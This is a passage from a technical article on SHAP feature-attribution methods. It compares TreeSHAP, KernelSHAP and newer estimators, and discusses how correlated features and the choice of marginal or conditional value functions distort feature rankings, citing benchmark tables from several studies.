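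The guarantee shows that the number of coalitions sampled need not grow exponentially with the number of features. It can't tell you how many coalitions a particular model needs, because it omits constant factors and γ is unknown in advance. It also bounds the combined error across all features, so a feature with a small SHAP value can still have a large relative error. Musco and Witter note that Tyler Chen and colleagues proved a comparable guarantee for KernelSHAP itself in 2025.

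The tests used boosted trees for eight datasets, and TreeSHAP calculated the correct values. For four of these datasets, the table shows the average squared error as a fraction of the sum of squared SHAP values, with ten coalitions per feature. "Basic KernelSHAP" samples coalitions with replacement and without pairing.

| Dataset | Features | Coalitions | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
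|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 80 | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Synthetic, correlated | 60 | 600 | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| US health survey | 79 | 790 | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 1,010 | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP halves the package's squared error on average, which reduces the typical error in a SHAP value by about 30%. On the crime data, the typical error falls from 15% to 12% of the overall size of the SHAP values. On most of these datasets, pairing made a bigger difference than the new sampling probabilities, cutting Leverage SHAP's squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried.

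### Adding interactions to the regression

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds columns for interactions to the regression. A column for fever and cough, for example, is 1 if the coalition contains both and 0 otherwise. After fitting, PolySHAP divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its features. For the patient with both symptoms, the regression now fits every coalition perfectly, with coefficients of 20 for fever, 20 for cough and 20 for the combination. Each symptom gets half of the combination's 20, for a total of 30.

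Fumagalli and colleagues used this method to explain why pairing helps with every kind of model. They proved that paired KernelSHAP gives the same SHAP values as a paired regression with a column for every two-way interaction, provided there are enough coalitions to fit the larger regression. Pairing therefore accounts for all two-way interactions without the extra columns. Mayer and Wüthrich's exactness result is a special case of this result.

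It also means that PolySHAP has to include three-way interactions to improve on paired KernelSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 prediction tasks, with 30 predictions for each. The table shows the mean squared error for five of the tasks, all using random forests. The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Features | Coalitions | KernelSHAP, unpaired | KernelSHAP, paired | PolySHAP with three-way interactions, paired |
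|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 1,140 | 0.84 | 0.040 | 0.0008 |
| Forest fires | 13 | 1,988 | 0.044 | 0.0049 | 0.0000004 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4,749 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| US health survey | 79 | 3,174 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | – |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 6,188 | 3.5 | 0.57 | – |

For bicycle rentals, adding three-way interactions to the regression cut the error of paired KernelSHAP by a factor of 50. The gain for breast cancer was much smaller, probably because the regression had 4,525 columns and only 4,749 coalitions to fit them. With 79 features, the regression would need more than 82,000 columns, so for the larger datasets Fumagalli and colleagues could include only some of the three-way interactions, and the improvement was modest. The error also fell modestly for a language model that classifies film reviews, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵.

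Fumagalli and colleagues also checked whether the estimates ranked each row's features correctly. With 60 or more features, PolySHAP did well at finding the top five, but simpler methods reproduced the full ranking better. They suspect that the difference comes mainly from features with small SHAP values.

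## When do TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP give the same ranking?

TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP may rank the features of the same tree model differently for two reasons. They may be computing different quantities, or KernelSHAP may have sampled too few coalitions. Sampling more coalitions helps only with the second problem.

### Four conditions for agreement

For the same tree model and the same explained rows, KernelSHAP converges to TreeSHAP's values if:

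- TreeSHAP uses the marginal value function, which means running the interventional version.
- Both methods use the same background rows.
- Both explain the same output, such as the log-odds.
- KernelSHAP samples enough coalitions.

The first condition is easy to miss. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) points out that, in the SHAP package, KernelSHAP always approximates the interventional values, while TreeSHAP's target depends on how the user sets up the explainer. Nadel and Wettenstein found that the package's interventional TreeSHAP has a 100-row limit, so the second condition can fail even when the user gives both methods the same data. Choosing 100 rows first and giving them to both methods avoids the problem. The third condition fails when the user gives KernelSHAP a function that returns probabilities but lets TreeSHAP explain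 the log-odds.

On a tree model we can measure the two causes separately, because interventional TreeSHAP has no sampling error:

KernelSHAP − path-dependent = (KernelSHAP − interventional) + (interventional − path-dependent)

The first bracket is estimation error and shrinks as the number of coalitions grows, but the second stays the same because it comes from a difference in definition. In the tree where the order of splits turned a tie at 20.0 into scores of 26.0 and 16.4, KernelSHAP gives both features a score of 20.0.

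If each tree splits on only one feature, the two TreeSHAP versions give the same values even when features are correlated, provided that the background data are the training rows counted in the trees. This is because no path contains a known feature that could give information about a missing one. KernelSHAP converges to those values too. Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two versions differ whenever features are correlated is therefore slightly too strong.

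Published comparisons often don't show which of the two causes made the rankings differ. On a German credit-risk dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP ranked the same ten features highest, seven of them in the same positions. Either cause could explain why the other three were in different positions. Running interventional TreeSHAP on the same background rows would show which one was responsible.

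### Noise that more rows cannot remove

Suppose KernelSHAP's estimate of a SHAP value φ is φ + e, where the error e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If we average signed estimates over many rows with independent errors, positive and negative errors cancel. But a global ranking is based on the average of the absolute values, so an error of −0.1 on a true value of 0 counts as 0.1.

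For a feature whose SHAP value is 0 in every row, the mean absolute estimate tends to

E|e| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.08. Averaging over 100 rows gives 0.080 ± 0.006, and 10,000 rows give 0.080 ± 0.0006, so adding rows makes the average more precise but doesn't correct its error. TreeSHAP would give this feature exactly 0 if the model never used it, but KernelSHAP's regression can attribute the effects of other features' interactions to it.

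When the true value isn't zero, the estimate's absolute value follows what statisticians call a folded normal distribution, with mean

E|φ + e| = σ√(2/π) × exp(−φ²/2σ²) + |φ| × P(|Z| < |φ|/σ)

where Z is a standard normal variable. With σ = 0.1, a true value of 0.1 becomes 0.117 on average, and a true value of 0.3 becomes 0.3001. The bias therefore hardly affects features with large SHAP values in most rows, and it inflates the scores at the bottom of the ranking.

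Noise can also put features in the wrong order, even if it is equal for all of them. Suppose a "rare" feature has a SHAP value of 1 or −1 in 5% of rows and 0 in the others, so its true score is 0.05. A "steady" feature has a value of 0.07 or −0.07 in every row, so its true score is 0.07 and it should rank higher. The table shows the scores that KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited rows, using the rule that quadrupling the coalitions halves σ.

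| Coalitions per row | σ | Unused feature (true score 0) | Rare feature (true score 0.05) | Steady feature (true score 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original number | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.099 |
| 4 times as many | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.074 |
| 16 times as many | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| 64 times as many | 0.0125 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.070 |

The rare feature gets almost the full bias because its true SHAP value is usually zero. KernelSHAP needs about 16 times as many coalitions to rank the two features correctly, and 64 times as many to separate them clearly.

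With a fixed number of model calls, we could get these extra coalitions by explaining fewer rows, say 625 instead of 10,000. But then only about 31 rows would show the rare feature having any effect. Getting the lower part of a ranking right may therefore require many model calls.

Root-mean-square scores are easier to correct than mean absolute scores. The average squared estimate is the average of φ² plus σ², so we can estimate σ² from repeated runs and subtract it before taking the square root. Another option is L1 regularization, which adds a penalty to the regression that sets small coefficients to zero. This can remove noise from unused features, but it can also erase small real effects. Lundberg and colleagues tried it on their kidney-disease model in 2019 and found it did not help.

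*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests whether the order of the features in a single explanation is statistically reliable. It avoids the folded distribution by flipping the sign of negative estimates and still treating them as normally distributed. The paper argues that this makes virtually no practical difference for the highest-ranking features. That seems right, but the shortcut does not account for the bias described here when estimates are near zero and their sign is uncertain.

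A low average error doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) explained the same texts repeatedly with different random seeds and compared the feature rankings. Sampling more altered texts made the rankings more stable but took more computation. On a dataset of Yelp reviews, the correlation between squared error and ranking stability was only −0.41. Whether an error changes the order depends on the gap between the features' SHAP values, so a tiny error can swap two nearly equal features and a large one can leave widely separated features in the same order.

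A rough way to estimate the noise level is to add an input column that the model ignores and see what score KernelSHAP gives it. Real features with similar scores may have no effect. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found that retraining also changes the order of features with near-zero scores. Sampling more coalitions does not prevent this.

### The 2019 timing experiments

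The original evidence for TreeSHAP's speed is now mainly of historical interest. Lundberg and colleagues trained 1,000-tree XGBoost models on randomly generated datasets with increasing numbers of features. They explained each model ten times with TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and an older sampling method called IME. They had to increase the number of samples in proportion to the number of features to keep the variability of KernelSHAP and IME roughly constant. TreeSHAP ran thousands of times faster and gave the same answer every time.

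They also estimated how long model-agnostic methods would take to explain their kidney-disease model, which had 333 features and data from 10,745 patient visits. Getting the standard deviation across repeated runs below 1% of the tenth-largest feature impact would have taken almost 2 CPU days for ordinary SHAP values and over 3 CPU years for interactions between pairs of features. The warning about "years of CPU time" in the paper's introduction therefore fits the interactions but not the ordinary values.

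Two CPU days is about 16 seconds per visit, which is slow but feasible. However, Lundberg and colleagues gave the model-agnostic methods a single background row and counted only the time spent running the model. With 100 background rows and the same number of coalitions, the estimate would rise to almost 200 CPU days. Their target, noise at 1% of the tenth-largest impact, was also strict. That much noise would give an unused feature a score of only about 0.8% of that impact, so someone who needs only the top ten features could stop sampling much earlier.

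The quadrature methods and WOODELF-HD described earlier have since made tree explainers faster. In their GPU test with the largest speed difference, Mohammadi and colleagues explained ten rows for a single tree with 16,384 leaves in about 2 milliseconds, while XGBoost's version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP took 122 milliseconds.

For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) compares KernelSHAP with a new method that computes exact marginal SHAP values or guaranteed bounds on them. On three tabular datasets, 100 repeated KernelSHAP runs at the largest sample sizes that fit in memory took 346, 123 and 351 seconds, and were still less accurate than the new method. A single run is much faster but ordinarily gives no estimate of its error. These times come from different models and hardware, so they are weak evidence of how much faster KernelSHAP has become since 2019.

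### Explaining a tree that imitates the model

TreeSHAP can also help explain models that aren't trees. One approach is to train a tree model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the other model's predictions, and then apply TreeSHAP to the surrogate.

Zhou and colleagues use a single small tree with a simple curve-fitting model in each leaf. To compute conditional values, they handle a split on a missing feature by training a random forest to predict from the known features which branch a row would take, instead of using the tree's overall counts. In the earlier example, path-dependent TreeSHAP returned 40 for a patient known only to have a cough. Using a forest that had learned how often the two symptoms occur together would give the true conditional value, 72. To limit computation, they use only a few features closely related to each split. With three such features, each split needs seven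 forests, plus one to choose the features.

They tested this on simulated data for which they could calculate the correct global importances. The table shows the squared error in the features' percentage shares, divided by the sum of the squared correct shares.

| Simulated function | Correlation | Surrogate tree | Marginal measure | Mean absolute TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 0.0042 |
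| Linear | 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| With interactions | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.028 |
| With interactions | 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.260 | 0.179 |

The benchmark is a conditional measure based on variance. At zero correlation, the marginal measure estimates the same quantity, so its small error comes from estimation. At a correlation of 0.9, nearly all of its error comes from being defined differently from the benchmark. The table is good evidence that the surrogate estimates conditional importance well, but it does not show that the marginal measure incorrectly measures what the model uses.

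A surrogate can also approximate the model poorly. *ShapShift* (2026) uses surrogate trees to explain why a neural network's average prediction differs between two groups of data. Trees grown in the standard way often left too much of the difference unexplained to be useful. Growing them to reduce the unexplained part helped moderately on home-loan data and a great deal on diabetes data.

The original model's SHAP values equal the surrogate's SHAP values plus those of the difference between the two models' predictions, by the additivity condition. Checking the surrogate's accuracy on real rows may not reveal how large this difference is, because marginal SHAP values depend on hybrid rows, which can look quite different from the surrogate's training data. If the goal is to match KernelSHAP, the surrogate should be trained and tested on hybrid rows as well.

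### Fitting trees to coalitions and correcting the error

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) present Tree MSR in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. Like KernelSHAP, it starts by evaluating a sample of coalitions for one row. It then trains boosted trees to predict a coalition's value from yes-or-no columns that show which features it contains, and computes these trees' Shapley values exactly. To correct for the trees' errors, it uses the sampled coalitions to estimate the errors' Shapley values and adds them to the trees' Shapley values.

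In the original fever-and-cough example, the coalition values for a patient with both symptoms are 20, 40, 40 and 80. Suppose the fitted trees get the first three right but predict 70 for the full coalition. The Shapley values from the trees are then 25 for each symptom. The remaining error is 10 when both symptoms are known and 0 otherwise. Correcting it adds 5 to each value, giving 30 and 30.

Trees overfit the coalitions they were trained on, so their errors there look too small. To estimate the correction, Tree MSR therefore splits the sample into ten parts, trains on nine, estimates the error on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. This makes the estimates unbiased, with a variance that depends on how large the trees' errors are. Skipping the split makes the method 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but the squared error is typically 1.8 times as large. If a linear regression replaces the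 trees and the split is skipped, the correction is always zero and the result is exactly Leverage SHAP.

The table shows the average squared error as a fraction of the sum of squared SHAP values, with 40 coalitions per feature.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1.57 × 10⁻³ | 5.43 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Forest fires | 6.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ |
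| Real estate | 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Bicycle rentals | 2.81 × 10⁻³ | 1.91 × 10⁻³ | 6.20 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Breast cancer | 2.30 × 10⁻³ | 9.73 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.14 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Synthetic, independent | 1.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.89 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.06 × 10⁻⁵ |
| US health survey | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.33 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Communities and crime | 9.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.45 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.58 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean | 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ |

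On average, KernelSHAP's squared error was 6.5 times as large as Tree MSR's, and Leverage SHAP's was 3.4 times as large. Taking square roots of the means gives a typical error of about 3% of the overall size of the SHAP values for KernelSHAP and 1.2% for Tree MSR. By the square-root rule, KernelSHAP would need about 260 coalitions per feature to match Tree MSR's accuracy.

Witter and colleagues used random forests for the datasets with 30 or more features, which may favor a method that fits trees. But they used neural networks for the smaller datasets, and Tree MSR's error on the census data was still about 90 times lower than KernelSHAP's. All the tests used a single reference row as the baseline. With very few coalitions, Tree MSR has too little data to fit its trees well and does worse than KernelSHAP. It also has to fit new trees for every explained row, which means 10,000 boosted models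 for a global ranking over 1,000 rows, so it makes most sense when the original model is slow to run.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that the leading error has the same form in KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and the regression-adjusted methods. Each method approximates the coalition values with a simpler function, and the error depends on what that function fails to capture and which coalitions the method samples. Their method, EASE, uses 20% of its budget to find where those failures matter most, then samples more coalitions there. In six tests, it had the lowest error at most budgets. The gains were clearest for an image classifier and two tasks that involved valuing sources of training data. They were smaller for three tabular models, where Witter and colleagues' approach came closest.

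Some researchers leave out the correction. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which divides credit among people who contributed training images to an image generator, fits boosted trees to sampled coalitions of contributors. It then runs interventional TreeSHAP with a row of zeros as the background. The resulting shares add up exactly to the fitted trees' output, so checking their sum can't show whether the trees are accurate.

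### Choosing a method

| Model and data | What the ranking should show | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble with background data | Marginal importance | Interventional TreeSHAP, or WOODELF for a large background set |
| Tree ensemble without background data | A quick first look | Path-dependent TreeSHAP |
| Tree ensemble with correlated features | Conditional importance | An estimator designed for conditional values |
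| Any model with up to about 11 features | Marginal importance | KernelSHAP with every coalition |
| Other models, few coalitions affordable | The top features | Paired KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP |
| Other models, 40 or more coalitions per feature | A more complete ranking | Tree MSR or EASE |
| Slow model, many rows to explain | Broad patterns | A surrogate tree, checked against KernelSHAP on a few hundred rows |

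For a tree model, there is little reason to use KernelSHAP unless the trees are inaccessible, for example because a company's server returns only predictions. For other models, one can start with a modest number of coalitions, double it, and see which positions in the ranking change. If only the top five features matter and they stay in place, more computation would add little. Features whose order keeps changing are best reported as tied.

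## How do correlated features distort the ranking?

Correlation affects a SHAP ranking through the way missing features are filled in. The marginal value function fills them in without using their correlation with the known features, so two features can rank at the top because of effects that almost always cancel. The conditional value function uses the correlation, so a feature can rank high even if the model never uses it.

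Three small models show how large these distortions can be. Their features are all standard normal, so each feature's average distance from its mean is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and we can calculate the scores without a simulation.

### A feature that the model never reads

For example, the model f = x₁ doesn't use x₂, another feature in the data that has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The marginal SHAP values are x₁ and 0, so the scores are 0.80 and 0.

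Under the conditional value function, x₂ gets credit for what it reveals about x₁. If we know only x₂, we expect x₁ to be 0.9x₂. Adding x₂ first therefore moves the expected output from 0 to 0.9x₂, while adding it second changes nothing because we already know x₁. The average of the two changes is 0.45x₂, which leaves x₁ − 0.45x₂ for x₁. The scores are about 0.50 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂. With perfect correlation, both would be 0.40.

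Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index (BMI). BMI's marginal SHAP values were zero, but when they included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit and the other features received less. A conditional ranking therefore depends on which unused features the analyst includes.

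### Large effects that cancel

Now let f = 6x₁ − 5x₂, with a correlation of 0.99. For a row with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction is 1, but the marginal SHAP values are 6 and −5. The scores are about 4.8 and 4.0, although the output lies only 1.0 from the base value on average (its standard deviation is √(36 + 25 − 59.4) ≈ 1.26). Least-squares regression often produces large opposite weights like these when two features carry nearly the same information.

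The scores describe the function correctly, since raising x₁ by 1 and leaving x₂ alone raises the output by 6. But the two features rarely differ by much in the data. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14, so in the hybrid row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for which the model returns 11, the difference is 14 standard deviations from its mean. The conditional scores are much smaller, at 0.57 and 0.44.

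This can reverse a ranking. Suppose we add 2x₃ to the model, where x₃ is independent of the other two features. x₃ contributes 4 to the variance of the output, while x₁ and x₂ together contribute 1.6. Both value functions give x₃ a score of 1.6, but it ranks last under the marginal value function and first under the conditional one.

### A duplicated feature

The third model is f = x₁ + 1.5x₂, with independent features. Both value functions give x₁ a score of 0.80 and x₂ a score of 1.20, so x₂ ranks first. Now suppose we add x₃, an exact copy of x₂, to the table. Under the conditional value function, whichever copy comes first in an ordering gets all the credit for the pair. Each copy therefore gets half on average, and x₂ falls to 0.60, below x₁.

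| Model | Correlation | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (x₂ unused) | 0.9 | 0.80, 0 | 0.50, 0.36 |
| 6x₁ − 5x₂ + 2x₃ | 0.99 between x₁ and x₂ | 4.8, 4.0, 1.6 | 0.57, 0.44, 1.6 |
| x₁ + 1.5x₂ (x₃ unused) | 1 between x₂ and x₃ | 0.80, 1.20, 0 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 |

The marginal scores in the last row depend on how the model divides the weight between the copies. Training could instead have produced weights of 0.75 and 0.75, which give scores of 0.60 and 0.60, or 6.5 and −5, which give scores of 5.2 and 4.0. All of these models make the same predictions for every input that can occur, and they have the same conditional scores.

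Kumar and colleagues work out how duplicating a feature changes conditional SHAP values in general. When the model has interactions, duplication also changes the values of features that weren't copied. In the original fever-and-cough tree, suppose we record fever with two thermometers that always agree. For the patient with both symptoms, cough now comes before both readings in a third of the orders, instead of half. Its SHAP value rises from 30 to (20 + 40 + 40)/3 = 33.3, and each thermometer gets 13.3. Fever's total drops from 30 to 26.7, even though the second thermometer adds no information.

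Duplicated features can distort fairness audits. If one copy is a sensitive attribute and the other is a harmless-looking proxy, two auditors can get different SHAP importance values for the same model depending on whether they count the proxy as a separate feature.

Partial correlation has a similar but weaker effect. Chen and colleagues use the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and explain a row in which every feature is 1. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ, their conditional SHAP values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. The two values get closer as ρ increases and both equal 2.5 when ρ = 1.

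### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal value function measures what a feature does to the output. Real properties such as height and weight influence each other or have common causes, but we can change one of the numbers that enter the model without changing the rest. Setting an input by hand, as the marginal function does, therefore isolates its effect. Observing an input's value also changes what we expect the other inputs to be, which mixes their influence on the output with its own.

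On this view, the 0.36 for the unused feature above is an error. Janzing and colleagues also say that Lundberg and Lee's 2017 marginal shortcut was better than the conditional definition it approximates. They wrote the paper partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP with more accurate conditional estimates.

They also ran an experiment with linear models. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 features in a dataset of smartphone movement recordings, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared the SHAP values with each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Marginal SHAP values came much closer to this benchmark than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the benchmark is the formula for the marginal SHAP value, so the result was almost guaranteed. The experiment therefore adds little support to the causal argument, which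 is still sound if the question is how the program responds to its inputs.

### Rows outside the support

The main objection to marginal SHAP values is that they depend on the model's output for rows that could never occur. These rows lie outside the support, the region of feature combinations that the data can take. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland raised this objection in work on risk management. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, such rows lead to implausibly large SHAP values for highly correlated features, as in the model with weights 6 and −5.

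Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from US census data in which a hybrid row can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with an engineered feature, x₃ = x₁x₂. Almost every hybrid row that keeps x₁ and x₂ but takes x₃ from another row breaks this equation. Because such rows were absent from the training data, the model's output for them depends on how it extrapolates, and two equally accurate models may extrapolate differently.

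People can also exploit the unrealistic rows that KernelSHAP creates. Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real rows but not on these unrealistic ones, so the sensitive feature gets little or no credit. Conditional SHAP values are safer in principle, but Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) show in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that people can manipulate them too by changing the model where data are sparse, even when the conditional expectations are accurate.

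Defenders of the conditional function also see some value in giving credit to features the model doesn't use. If a lender removes gender from its model, other features may still act as proxies for it. Marginal SHAP values would be zero for gender, while conditional ones can reveal its indirect influence. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the marginal function requires evaluating the model on inputs outside the data's support and the conditional function requires modeling how all the features are related.

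### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues reply that neither function is right in general. They use two experiments to illustrate that marginal SHAP values are "true to the model" and conditional ones are "true to the data".

The first experiment trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP value. It then replaced up to ten features with their means, starting at the top of each ranking, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. They fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is good evidence that conditional values are a poor guide to changing this model's output, since they give credit to features that have little or no weight in it. However, replacing a feature with its mean changes the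 log-odds of a linear model by exactly the feature's marginal SHAP value, so the test favors the marginal ranking by design. The test also changes only the values entered into the model, while a real applicant who raises their income may change several other features too.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 genes and some noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and ranked all the genes by mean absolute SHAP value. At every cutoff in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both did better than chance.

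The lasso may keep the wrong gene from a correlated group. A marginal ranking then gives the right gene zero, while a conditional ranking spreads the credit across the group, so the right gene still gets some. But changing the model worked about as well as changing the ranking. Chen and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, and its marginal ranking also found more of the true genes than the lasso's marginal ranking did. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours on a laptop.

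Their distinction settles much of the dispute, because the two sides are mostly answering different questions, but practical problems remain. Someone who wants to explain the model still has to accept model outputs for inputs outside the data's support, and someone who wants to explain the data has to estimate conditional expectations. An explanation that is "true to the data" is also not necessarily causal. In the gene experiment, a conditional ranking assigns importance to genes that had no effect on the response but correlate with those that did.

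### The Bank of England staff simulation

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, published a simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the staff blog Bank Underground. They created two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation between pairs was about 0.20 and a few pairs were more strongly correlated. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance.

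They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They compared each ranking with the true one for the top ten features using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

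With independent features, every method had a rank correlation close to 1. With correlated features, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. For comparison, if the most important of ten features drops to sixth place and the next five each move up one, the correlation is 0.82. If it drops to last place and the other nine each move up one, the correlation is 0.45. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no true effect ranked high.

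This is strong evidence against reading a single ranking as a list of what drives the outcome. It is weaker evidence about SHAP itself, for a few reasons:

- The benchmark is the formula that generated the data, not the model. If a random forest relies on a correlated stand-in for a true driver, a ranking that shows this is right about the model, but the simulation counts it as wrong.
- For a linear regression, correlation doesn't enter the marginal SHAP formula, so any disagreement must come from errors in the estimated weights or from features with different spreads.
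- Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation is harmful. But their data also contained stronger correlations, and the experiment does not separate the two.
- They don't state which value function their SHAP values used.

A conditional ranking would not necessarily have scored better because, by design, it moves credit away from the true weights. Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use. They recommend explaining groups of related features instead, and testing how the output responds to structured "what if" changes.

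### Analysts who saw different versions

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to the people who use the explanations. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, including the marginal and conditional ones. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on cases from five datasets. For each case, participants saw the model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values in one of the eight versions, then decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence.

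No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times as high with conditional values as with no explanation, and 0.76 times as high with marginal values. Neither difference was statistically significant. But conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the 11% increase with marginal values was not significant. Because conditional values raised confidence without reliably improving accuracy, there is reason for caution in showing them to decision-makers.

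The accuracy results do not rule out real differences, since the 95% interval for conditional values runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. The conditional explanations were also less precise. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the Shapley values so that all eight versions would be fast enough, and it identified the top feature correctly 80% of the time for marginal values and 63% for conditional ones. The participants judged single cases, so the study does not show how people would use a global ranking.

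### Estimating the conditional distribution

A conditional ranking is hard to estimate because every coalition needs its own conditional expectation. The simplest estimate averages the model's output over the rows that match the explained row on the coalition's features, but with continuous data, usually the only match is the explained row itself. Every coalition with at least one feature then has the same value, the model's prediction for that row, so all features get equal SHAP values. Yeh and colleagues prove that a popular alternative, which trains one large network to predict the values of all coalitions, has the same solution if the network is flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly.

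Practical methods therefore have to assume something about the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compares several. Some assume a particular joint distribution, such as the normal, and draw the missing features from it. Others give more weight to training rows that resemble the row being explained, or train a generative model to produce the missing features. Another fits a separate regression for each coalition to predict the model's output from the known features alone.

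In a simulation with eight normally distributed features, the methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution were the most accurate. When Olsen and Christensen changed the distribution, these methods became notably less accurate. For the separate regressions, they tried TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables that can make predictions from a new table without further training.

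The table shows their results on real data. The error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated value of a coalition, so part of it is unavoidable. "Marginal" means the method treated the features as independent.

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Marginal | Best TabPFN version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.169 |
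| Abalone, all features | 8 | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.180 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

In the abalone data, where features are strongly correlated, marginal Shapley values are far from conditional ones. On the wine data, TabPFN's error is almost twice that of the best method, although Olsen and Christensen describe it as only marginally worse where it doesn't win. The model there was a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and tree-based regressions approximated it better.

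Computing time is still the main obstacle. With 14 features, there are 16,384 coalitions. Explaining 162 people from the census data took TabPFN nearly three days on a GPU with its default setting, or about 11 hours with a slightly less accurate one. A tree-based alternative took 35 days on a CPU. These times are for exact calculations over every coalition. Sampling coalitions would be faster but add noise. For linear models with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues found a way to do the slowest part of the calculation once and reuse the result for every row.

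*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation but needs more caution. It assumes normally distributed features and replaces those missing from a coalition with their conditional means. It also samples fewer coalitions whose members are highly correlated, then reweights the sample to correct for this. The paper reports more stable rankings than KernelSHAP's. But filling in the mean gives the correct conditional expectation only if the model is linear in the missing features, and the paper tests the method on XGBoost models, which are generally nonlinear. Because of the reweighting, sampling fewer redundant coalitions can reduce noise but can't change the values that the estimates converge to.

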